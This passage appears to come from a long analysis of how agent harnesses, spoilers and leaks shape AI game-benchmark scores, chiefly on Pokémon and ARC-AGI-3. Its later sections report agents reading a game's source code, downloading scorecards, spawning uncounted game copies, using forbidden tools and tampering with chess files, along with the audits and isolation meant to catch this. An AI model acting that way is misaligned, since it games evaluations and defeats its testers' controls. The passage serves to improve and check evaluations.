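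The organisers ran five models in one harness of their own. It had a pathfinder, a way to look up knowledge, and separate helpers for fighting battles, solving gym puzzles and criticising the agent's play.

| Player | Time to the first gym victory |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Average human player | 1:22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2:24 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6:25 to 20:45 |

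*Hours and minutes, from Karten and colleagues. GPT-5.2 was between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude.*

These runs can be used to compare models because they all used the same harness, but the comparison holds only for that harness and under a running clock. The clock favors models that answer quickly. Gemini 3 Pro finished later than Gemini 3 Flash even though it used fewer actions.

Changing the harness made an even bigger difference. Without one, the models completed practically 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. In general coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, the same models that succeeded in the organisers' harness did better than with no harness but lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions.

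Entrants in the competition could build their own agents, and 6 of 22 teams completed the route. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the task into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through practice. The resulting agent finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, less than half the time of the best agent that relied on a language model during play. Team Deepest came fifth by time but used the fewest actions, 649 compared with Heatz's 1,608.

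Deepest stressed that its agent had no privileged access to the game's state and planned routes only across tiles it had seen. But the agent still had spoilers, in the form of a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as which creature to choose against the first gym leader, and reference pictures of buildings it had to find.

Newer models need much less support. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, in a harness that gave it only the picture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says Anthropic reported the same of Claude Fable 5 with a "minimal, vision-only harness". *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* explains that Anthropic had removed a critic model and a set of hints about the picture, both of which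 earlier versions had included. These two wins are better evidence of what the models can do than any of the 2025 runs, but "minimal" has no set definition, and two companies can mean different things by it.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) shows how giving models the same test can reveal differences that a list of completed games would not. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in *Blue* after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

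### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-measured case because ARC Prize has run the same models in two official harnesses. The second harness followed a July 2026 complaint from OpenAI, which wanted to know why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI found two causes in the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from a record of past moves and its own brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then ran the public games with a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries (compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

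ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which adds retained reasoning and compaction. It ran GPT-6 Astra in both on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
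|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

*GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.*

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When the effort level is the same, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium effort. More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter, where Astra had little room to improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort.

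Constantin also traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the two known scores in the table for models A and B, these come from different harnesses, but here most of the missing results exist. In the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or by about 55 points. Changing the harness then adds another 37. If the harness changes first, Sol reaches at most 38.3%, and switching to Astra then adds at least 61 points. The 38.3% is an upper limit because OpenAI's test used the public games, which are easier.

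So the model accounts for more than half of the difference either way. The comparison that spread was misleading, but Constantin's headline overcorrects by crediting the harness instead of the model.

### When the ranking changes

In November 2026, which of two newer models scored higher depended on the harness. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without stating the harness, but a score so far above 79% almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter.

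| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

*ARC-AGI-3 scores of two models in November 2026.*

Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points in the Standard harness and trails by about two in the Provider Adapter. The smaller gap may be chance, since each score comes from a single run and both models are close to the maximum. The Provider Adapter also differs slightly between the models, because each company's version uses that company's own memory features. It therefore compares OpenAI's model and memory system with Anthropic's.

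ARC Prize's list gives each model one ARC-AGI-3 score, which makes such differences easy to miss. GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the Standard harness, is in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%.

A better harness can also nearly eliminate the gap between two models' scores. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that shows the model pictures of the game and lets it look back at any earlier picture. On the public games, Claude Opus 5 scored 40.68 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 with the official harness. With the VISTA harness, they scored 100 and 99. Once both models finish every game efficiently, the test can no longer show which one is better.

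Han and colleagues added the parts of VISTA one after another with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Harness | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Official harness, each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33 |
| The same, each screen as a picture | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | 51.66 |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes, advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| All past pictures stored for inspection | 94.10 |
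| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 |

*GPT-5.6 Sol in increasingly rich harnesses, from Han and colleagues.*

The biggest gain, 34 points, came from showing the model the same grid as a picture, which gave it no new information about the game. But when Han and colleagues put the number grids back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with pictures. The benefit of pictures therefore depended on the model's memory, adding 34 points when its memory was poor and almost nothing when it was good.

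### Taking the gap apart

OpenAI changed two settings at once and reported only their combined effect. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) changed one component at a time, testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games from the public set (FT09, SB26, R11L and CD82).

Lencevicius used four versions of the harness. The first, the Standard harness, drops old messages and contains one sentence inviting the model to write down anything it wants to carry forward. The second replaces old messages with a summary written by the model. The third also removes the invitation to take notes, because the Provider Adapter doesn't have one. The fourth adds the model's earlier reasoning, which makes it the same as the Provider Adapter.

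| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summaries, with invitation to take notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summaries, without invitation | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

*RHAE of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Lencevicius.*

The gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter is 71.83 − 9.24 = 62.59 points. Each step's share is its change in the mean divided by this gap:

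summaries: (63.08 − 9.24) / 62.59 = 86%

removing the invitation: (36.32 − 63.08) / 62.59 = −43%

keeping the reasoning: (71.83 − 36.32) / 62.59 = 57%

The shares add up to 100% only because one of them is negative. Removing the invitation lost 27 points, so the first 27 points gained in the last step only made up for that loss. If Lencevicius had left the invitation in, keeping the reasoning might have added as little as nine points, or more if notes and reasoning help each other, but nobody ran that version.

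The 86% matters for the dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize because summaries and notes need no special feature from the model's maker, so ARC Prize could give them to every model. On these four games, that would have closed most of the gap while keeping a common harness.

Lencevicius says the numbers are "not very" firm. Each entry in the table is one counted run, and runs vary a lot. An earlier run of the Standard harness on FT09 scored 58.17 with the same settings, compared with 18.11 for the counted run. A run of FT09 without the invitation ended in an error, and Lencevicius replaced it after seeing how far it had got. Using that run instead, which scored 71.43, lowers the share for keeping the reasoning from 57% to 35%. The share for summaries is more robust. It falls only to 83% with the other Standard run on FT09, though resampling the four games gives a range from 54% to 100%. Lencevicius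 chose these four games because they already had a large gap.

A separate experiment shows why lost messages can do so much damage. In a simple task, gpt-6-luna saw a fact early on and had to pick it from ten options after the harness had deleted the message that contained it. The model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it couldn't, about what guessing would achieve. Inviting it to take notes raised its success rate to 28.5%.

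In ARC-AGI-3, an agent learns many facts that it can't look up again. It can't return to a level it has completed, and a conclusion such as "the blue tile changes the key" may exist only in the model's reasoning. If the agent loses that conclusion, it has to use more actions to find it again, and those actions count toward its RHAE score.

### Models that write their own harness

If the problem with harnesses is that they add their designers' intelligence to the model's, it might be fairer for each model to build its own. Kenny reported that Astra did this for NetHack, but one success doesn't show how reliably models can do it or whether they improve with practice.

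*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The model started with documentation, a nearly empty code repository and a general coding tool. It wrote a complete harness, which then ran the same model on five development games. Next, the model received the scores, costs and full records of these games and could revise its code. It did this twice, without human help. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on the other 20 games, from which the model had received no results. They ran this procedure three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for a total of 27 harnesses with two revisions each.

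The harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect. The revisions helped much less than the feedback suggested:

| | Average change after two revisions |
|---|---|
| Five development games | +8.42 points |
| Twenty other games | +2.80 points |

*Change in RHAE, from Lehmann and Vahdati.*

The gain on the other games has a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so it might be zero. It was positive for 15 harnesses and negative for 12. The models never kept the old version, even when the new one was worse. Choosing the version that did best on the development games would have raised the average gain to 4.53 points.

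The remaining 5.62 points of the improvement (8.42 − 2.80) depended on knowing the games. The models had fitted their code to the five games they had feedback on, as a human developer might, so having a model write the harness doesn't prevent this problem.

Lehmann and Vahdati also ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games, and the scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. Differences of two or three points between single runs, which people often quote as progress, can therefore easily be chance.

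Adapting the harness to a single game seems to work better than trying to improve it for all games. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let models revise the harness for the game they were playing. On ARC-AGI-3, this scored 80% higher than spending the same budget on repeated attempts with a fixed harness. On a set of ordinary computer tasks, revising the harness did no better than repeated attempts. The matched budget matters because any method given five attempts will look good next to one given a single attempt.

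### Should an official test include memory?

ARC Prize's human testers could remember their earlier thinking throughout the game. Compared with them, an agent whose reasoning disappears after each move has a handicap unrelated to exploration or planning. OpenAI adds that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning and that its products keep it, so, on this view, the Standard harness tests a version of the model that hardly anyone uses.

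The case for a common minimal harness is that it holds the software constant. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra play in the same harness, a better summary feature can't explain the difference between them. A common harness is also fair to small developers, including those that publish a model without a polished service around it. The tester can also read everything that passes from one move to the next. But with the Provider Adapter, the retained reasoning is opaque, according to ARC Prize, so an outsider who studies the log can't tell what the model knew when it chose an action.

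But a harness that is the same for everyone measures how well each model copes with that harness, not the model alone. The Standard harness rewards models that write down what they will need later, which is a real but rather narrow ability. Fable 5.2 may lead there because it takes better notes, or because losing its reasoning hurts it less. Lencevicius's results suggest that even one sentence in the prompt can matter a great deal, so even a "minimal" harness involves choices that favour some models.

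The Provider Adapter is useful to a company buying a service, since it is close to what the company will get. A researcher comparing models needs a common harness, preferably several. ARC Prize is right to run both, because the two scores for a model are more informative together than either is alone. It would help if its list of results showed them side by side.

### Is a game-general harness a spoiler?

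Retained reasoning, summaries and a notebook that starts blank often help an agent a great deal in using what it has learned, but they contain nothing about the game except what the agent put there. A game-general harness is therefore not a spoiler, and Astra's score of 99.9% is no more spoiled than its score of 62.7%.

The Pokémon harnesses are different because they mixed general support with knowledge of the game.

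| Part of a harness | Usable unchanged on an unknown game? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning, summaries, blank notes | Yes | Nothing |
| VISTA's store of past pictures | Yes | Nothing |
| Gemini's minimap | No, it reads *Pokémon*'s memory | Exact layout of places already explored |
| Gemini's boulder helper | Only in games with similar puzzles | That such puzzles exist and need careful planning |
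| Deepest's guidebook | No | Where to go and which creature to choose |

*Parts of harnesses, from general support to spoilers.*

Results on other games are stronger evidence that a harness is general than a developer's statement that it is. Han and colleagues used VISTA with little adaptation on 44 browser games from two other benchmarks, where it did much better than a minimal harness with the same model. This makes it hard to argue that VISTA contains hidden knowledge of ARC-AGI-3.

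Such knowledge can also get into a harness through selection. A developer may try 50 ways of writing summaries, run each on the 25 public games and keep the best. The winning version might not mention any game, and its code would look general to anyone inspecting it. But the developer chose it partly because it happened to suit those 25 games, so its score on them will be somewhat too high. Measuring how much too high requires testing it on games that played no part in the choice.

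## Spoilers that get in unasked, and how testers check for them

A language model's training data covers much of the public web, including walkthroughs, wikis and the source code of games like NetHack, so a model may start a game with information from these sources even in a harness that contains no hints. Nobody outside the model's maker has a list of the games this data covers, whereas a developer who picks a harness by its scores on 25 public games knows which games influenced the choice.

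An agent that can run programs may also come across spoilers during the test, on a website or in a file that the tester forgot to block. Nobody decided to give the agent these spoilers, so a developer can honestly leave them out of the list of inputs.

### What a model knows before its first move

In *Pokémon Red*, thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City. The player can get past them by buying a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. Human players have to explore to find this out, but *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 can explain it without playing.

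Testers quizzed leading models on how to progress through four *Pokémon* games. The models gave nearly perfect answers about the official games *Red* and *Crystal*, but got less than 30% right on *Brown* and *Prism*, which fans made with new regions and altered rules.

Ashok and colleagues then had the same agent, using Gemini 3.6 Flash, play *Red* and *Brown*. On the first screen of *Red*, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had chosen its first Pokémon, beaten its rival, walked to the next city and returned to deliver a parcel. Then its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose another first Pokémon. In *Brown*, the player has to walk south to the next town to get a Pokémon, but the agent wandered in and out of houses and never left the first town.

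The plan on the first screen is the best evidence, because nothing on that screen could have suggested Professor Oak. The difference in progress is weaker evidence, because the opening of *Brown*, where the player has to find another town, may be harder. Testing a few people who had never played either game could have settled this.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had probably also read how to finish *Pokémon FireRed* before they won it from pictures alone. Their wins are good evidence that they can read a screen and carry out a very long plan, but much weaker evidence that they could have worked out the plan by exploring.

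A model can recall a solution and still fail to use it. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, gave models a ten-question quiz about particular situations in the games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no prior knowledge. GPT-4o mixed real and false memories in its answers to three questions, yet it played worse than Claude. In one case it had the right solution but failed to carry it out.

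TextQuests offers similar evidence. Walkthroughs for Infocom's games have been online for decades, but GPT-5 still gained 32 points when it received the hint booklets. If it could have recalled the solutions, the booklets would have added little. These models are from 2025, though, and a newer model may remember more and use it better.

### New games, altered games and hidden names

The obvious remedy is to test models on games they can't have read about. *OmniGameArena* (2026) introduces new games, including one about staying on a platform and one about delivering orders faster than a rival. To check whether models remembered the games, it showed them screenshots and asked them to describe the rules. It concluded that the risk of prior knowledge was substantially lower. The check is hard to interpret in borderline cases, because a model that correctly describes a platform game may remember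 it or just know what platform games are like.

A single person can also write a new game. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (derekjames, 2026) describes a text adventure with ten rooms and three keys, written from scratch so that no model would have seen it. In the hardest puzzle, a crank rotates a room two rooms away. The player hears a grinding sound and has to walk around to find out what changed.

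No model finished the game between April and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 then finished it in 76 turns, while perfect play takes 48. It first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, then that it opened a lock. On its way back from checking the lock, it noticed an open passage and understood what the crank did. It also wasted seven turns on three wrong hypotheses about a magnifying glass.

These mistakes make a memorised solution unlikely. derekjames would have been suspicious of a win without mistakes. Before accepting the result, derekjames checked the system for leaked hints and found none.

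The game was new to Opus 5, but the developer had spent four months refining the harness on this one dungeon and changed it again the night before the win. The harness made the model track its hypotheses and map causes and effects, which suits a puzzle about a distant crank very well. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 can solve unfamiliar puzzles with this kind of support, but it doesn't show how well the support would work in other games. The article also explains how to get all three keys, so future models may read the solution in training.

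Altering a known game takes less work than writing a new one. The fan-made *Pokémon* games are altered this way, and General Game Playing replaces meaningful words with nonsense. If the change is too small, most of a model's old knowledge still applies, but a larger change can make that knowledge harmful. For example, if an altered game moves the professor to another town, a model that remembers the original may search the wrong houses for longer than a model that remembers nothing. A low score then partly measures how quickly the model gives up a false belief, which is a useful ability but different from exploring.

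Testers can also hide the name of the game. This makes it harder for a model to recall or search for a walkthrough, unless it recognises the game from the screen. Hiding the name "Pokémon Red", for example, would hardly help, since the characters and towns in the game still have their usual names.

### Comparing public and hidden games

VideoGameBench and ARC Prize keep some games secret, which lets testers compare a model's scores on secret and public games without knowing what was in its training data. If the model does much better on the public games, it may have learned about them in advance.

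ARC Prize allows a community result's public and semi-private scores to differ by up to 15 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3, 10 on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 on ARC-AGI-2. The limits vary because the relative difficulty of the two sets differs between versions. According to the current policy, the public games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder, and ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games.

This is the opposite of what ARC Prize wrote at launch, when it presented the public games as an easier demonstration set. The policy doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fit the older description better. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. But this is only one model, and it may have done better on the public games because it had prior information about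 them.

It matters a great deal which set is harder. Let *s* be the number of points that spoilers add to the public score, and *e* the number of extra points an unspoiled agent would get on the semi-private games because they are easier. Then

public score − semi-private score = s − e

and ARC Prize accepts any result between −15 and 15. If the semi-private games are worth 10 points more (*e* = 10), spoilers can add up to 25 points to the public score before the result fails. If they are worth 10 points less (*e* = −10), spoilers can add only 5. Nobody can work out *s* from the two scores without knowing *e*.

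The check also gets stricter as scores rise. An agent that scores 14% on the public games passes even if it scores zero on the semi-private ones, while an agent that scores 100% on the public games needs at least 85% on the semi-private ones. This is sensible, because near-perfect scores attract the most attention.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between models' scores on the public and semi-private games, and treats a narrowing gap as a sign that the semi-private games may have leaked. This test works if models do better on the public games, because a leak then raises the lower score. If the semi-private games are easier, as they are according to the policy, a leak raises the higher score and widens the gap. The gap also disappears when models approach 100% on both sets, whether or not anything has leaked.

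A high score on hidden games is therefore more informative than the gap. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness on the semi-private games, so walkthroughs of the public games can't explain it. Leaked games could explain it only if an earlier official test had exposed them. To limit this risk, ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

### Leaks during a run

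Hidden games don't help a developer who can access only the public ones. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested an agent on the 25 public games in May. Like Schema, the agent wrote each game's rules as a Python program and used the program to plan. This required it to read files and run code, which gave it more ways to find outside information than an agent has when it can only press the game's keys.

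Rodionov had already taken precautions. The agent ran in an isolated container, and the prompt mentioned neither the game nor ARC. But traces of both names remained in places the agent could inspect, and it had internet access. A later audit found two kinds of unintended access:

- An agent could work out which game it was playing and search the web for published scorecards or solutions.
- An agent could start a second copy of the game and try out moves there that did not count towards its score.

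The web search could replace exploration with somebody else's results, and the second copy removed the cost of mistakes.

Rodionov found one clear case of outside material. In an old run of the game dc22, GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a scorecard or something similar. In an even older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have used a second copy of a game. Several other agents tried to search the web but apparently found nothing useful. Simpler versions of the agent, which had fewer restrictions on how to work, were more likely to do these things.

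Rodionov discarded all results from the leaky setup, not just the run with the scorecard. This was right, because the audit could have missed other cases. The repaired setup removed the names, blocked all internet access except the connection to the model, and prevented a second copy of a game from starting. In this setup, GPT-5.5 scored 58.12% and finished 15 games, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.29% and finished 8.

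It is hard to tell how much the leaks helped. In the repaired setup, GPT-5.5 didn't complete a single level of dc22, which might suggest that the scorecard had helped it before. But GPT-5.4, usually the weaker model, completed four levels of the same game. In another game, tn36, GPT-5.5 did much better in the repaired setup than it usually had in the leaky one. Scores vary so much between runs that a leak's effect in a single game is easy to miss.

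Rodionov's July follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, kept the repaired setup and tested newer versions of the agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that checked its program against past observations finished all 25 games and scored about 99%. A version that only had to describe the rules in words scored 95.97% at maximum effort.

The follow-up describes these scores as "public-set saturation only". GPT-5.6 came out after the public games, so it might recognise them from the screen even without their names. This caution is reasonable, but memorisation doesn't seem very likely because the model's training data ended before most of the games came out. In the May test, GPT-5.5 had no obvious advantage in the three games that had been public for longer, averaging about 45% on those and 60% on the rest. One of the three was ls20, the game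 Rodionov had mostly used to develop the agent.

### A perfect score from the source code

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a leak that was much easier to mistake for success. Kepler is a harness that works much like Schema. In one run, the agent looked through the files it could reach, found the game's source code and read all 2,172 lines. It then scored 100 without building a model of the game from its own observations.

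The run looked better than honest play, with fewer actions and no wrong predictions, and Wu had already cited it as evidence that the harness worked. A clean rerun scored 46.91, and Wu voided the original result. The source code probably helped a lot in this game, but chance may explain part of the 53-point drop, because in another game a rerun with an unchanged setup raised the score from 47.6 to 100.

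Wu also tried to measure what the harness contributed by having six agents play without it, and concluded that it gave almost no advantage. Wu had to withdraw the claim because all six agents had found the harness's tools on the disk and used them. The tools gave the agents no information about the games, so they were not spoilers, but their use still invalidated the experiment.

In both cases, Wu had relied on instructions and file locations to keep agents out of the files, but neither prevented an agent from opening them. In a 2025 study, Palisade Research reported more deliberate behaviour, in which some reasoning models, told to win against a strong chess program, tampered with the game's files instead of winning by legal moves.

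### Nvidia's audit

In July 2026, Furgale, Klingler and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia published *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, which describes a framework in which an AI agent is an ordinary object in a Python program. They used it to play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with one agent per game and a limit of two hours. Each agent had 50 lines of instructions on how to build and test a model of a game, and managed its own memory. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents scored 85.1%.

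ARC Prize had measured 13.3% for the bare model on the same games. Furgale and colleagues call the difference a 6.4-fold effect of the harness, but note that the two tests had different budgets. The low baseline also exaggerates the effect, because OpenAI had already got 38.3% from the same model with retained reasoning and summaries. Nvidia's more specific methods therefore account for at most about 47 points of the 72-point difference.

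Such a large gain could also come from a leak, and Furgale and colleagues took unusual care to rule this out. They prohibited agents from using the internet, finding out a game's identity or source code, or reading material from other games or runs. The operating system enforced many of these limits, so those did not depend on the agents' cooperation. The agents saw a meaningless alias in place of each game's name.

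While the 25 games were running, an automated audit examined the agents' code and the results of their tool calls every half hour, 18 times in total. It found no leakage, and none of the 13,335 logs contained a game's real name. One agent tried to search the file system for its own alias, but a guard blocked the command. The researchers disclosed a weakness in that guard, but no agent used it, and a second barrier would still have kept the source code unreadable.

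This is much better evidence than a general assurance that the agents behaved well, but the audit covered only the run itself. It couldn't show whether GPT-5.6 recognised any of the games, or how much the researchers had learned from ARC-AGI-3 when they built an earlier system for it. A test on the hidden games would address both questions.

### What logs, replays, code review and isolation can show

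| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which files, websites and tools the agent used, as far as the software recorded them | Unrecorded access, or access that nobody recognises as a leak |
| Replays | That a list of actions produces the reported score | How the agent found those actions |
| Code review | What the harness contains and what it lets the agent reach | What the agent did, and game knowledge that doesn't mention the game by name |
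| Isolation | That a particular route was closed | Routes nobody thought of, and anything the model already knew |

*Four checks for spoilers and their limits.*

Replays are good for catching scoring errors. One of Kepler's earlier sets of runs scored 100 on Wu's computer but only 94.42 when ARC Prize's server replayed the actions, because two recordings contained clicks outside the grid that the local copy of the game had accepted. But a replay of the run that used the source code would have shown nothing wrong, because its actions were legal.

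A replay may still raise suspicion if the agent never explores or makes a mistake. This clue is getting less useful as models improve, because very efficient play is no longer unusual for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

If the software kept logs, they can show the cause directly. For the Kaggle contest, Frieder recorded the exact text going into and out of the model. Developers who use a company's model over the internet usually can't do this, because the company keeps part of the model's reasoning private.

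Reviewing the code can reveal hints in a prompt or a connection to an unknown service. ARC Prize reviews the code of community entries before verifying them, partly to make sure that they don't record the semi-private games. But an agent that can write programs may run its own code instead of the code a reviewer has read. Kepler's route planner crashed every time an agent called it, and Wu didn't notice during five sets of runs because the agents wrote replacements.

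Isolation is the only one of these checks that prevents a leak instead of looking for one afterwards. However, Rodionov's first setup was already isolated in a container, so readers can infer little about what an agent could reach from the word "isolated" alone. Rodionov doesn't claim that the repaired setup is secure against every agent either. A capable agent might change its own configuration and re-enable a disabled function, although none has done so in the recorded runs.

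A clean audit is more reassuring when the audit catches a larger share of leaks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs contain a leak, and that an audit catches 80% of them with no false alarms. It flags 80 runs, and 20 of the remaining 920, or about 2%, still contain a leak. If the audit catches only 20%, then 80 of the remaining 980 contain one, or about 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% before the audit.

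None of these researchers reported what share of leaks their checks catch, and Wu states that the published list of Kepler's checks doesn't estimate it. Repeating an audit doesn't necessarily catch more leaks. If Nvidia's software can't recognise some kind of leak, it will miss that kind on all 18 passes.

Testers could measure an audit's catch rate by planting harmless leaks, such as a file with a fake solution, and counting how many it finds. They can also check the barriers before a run by trying to open the forbidden files from the agent's account. Wu recommends this kind of test for any future comparison with and without Kepler, but hasn't yet completed one.
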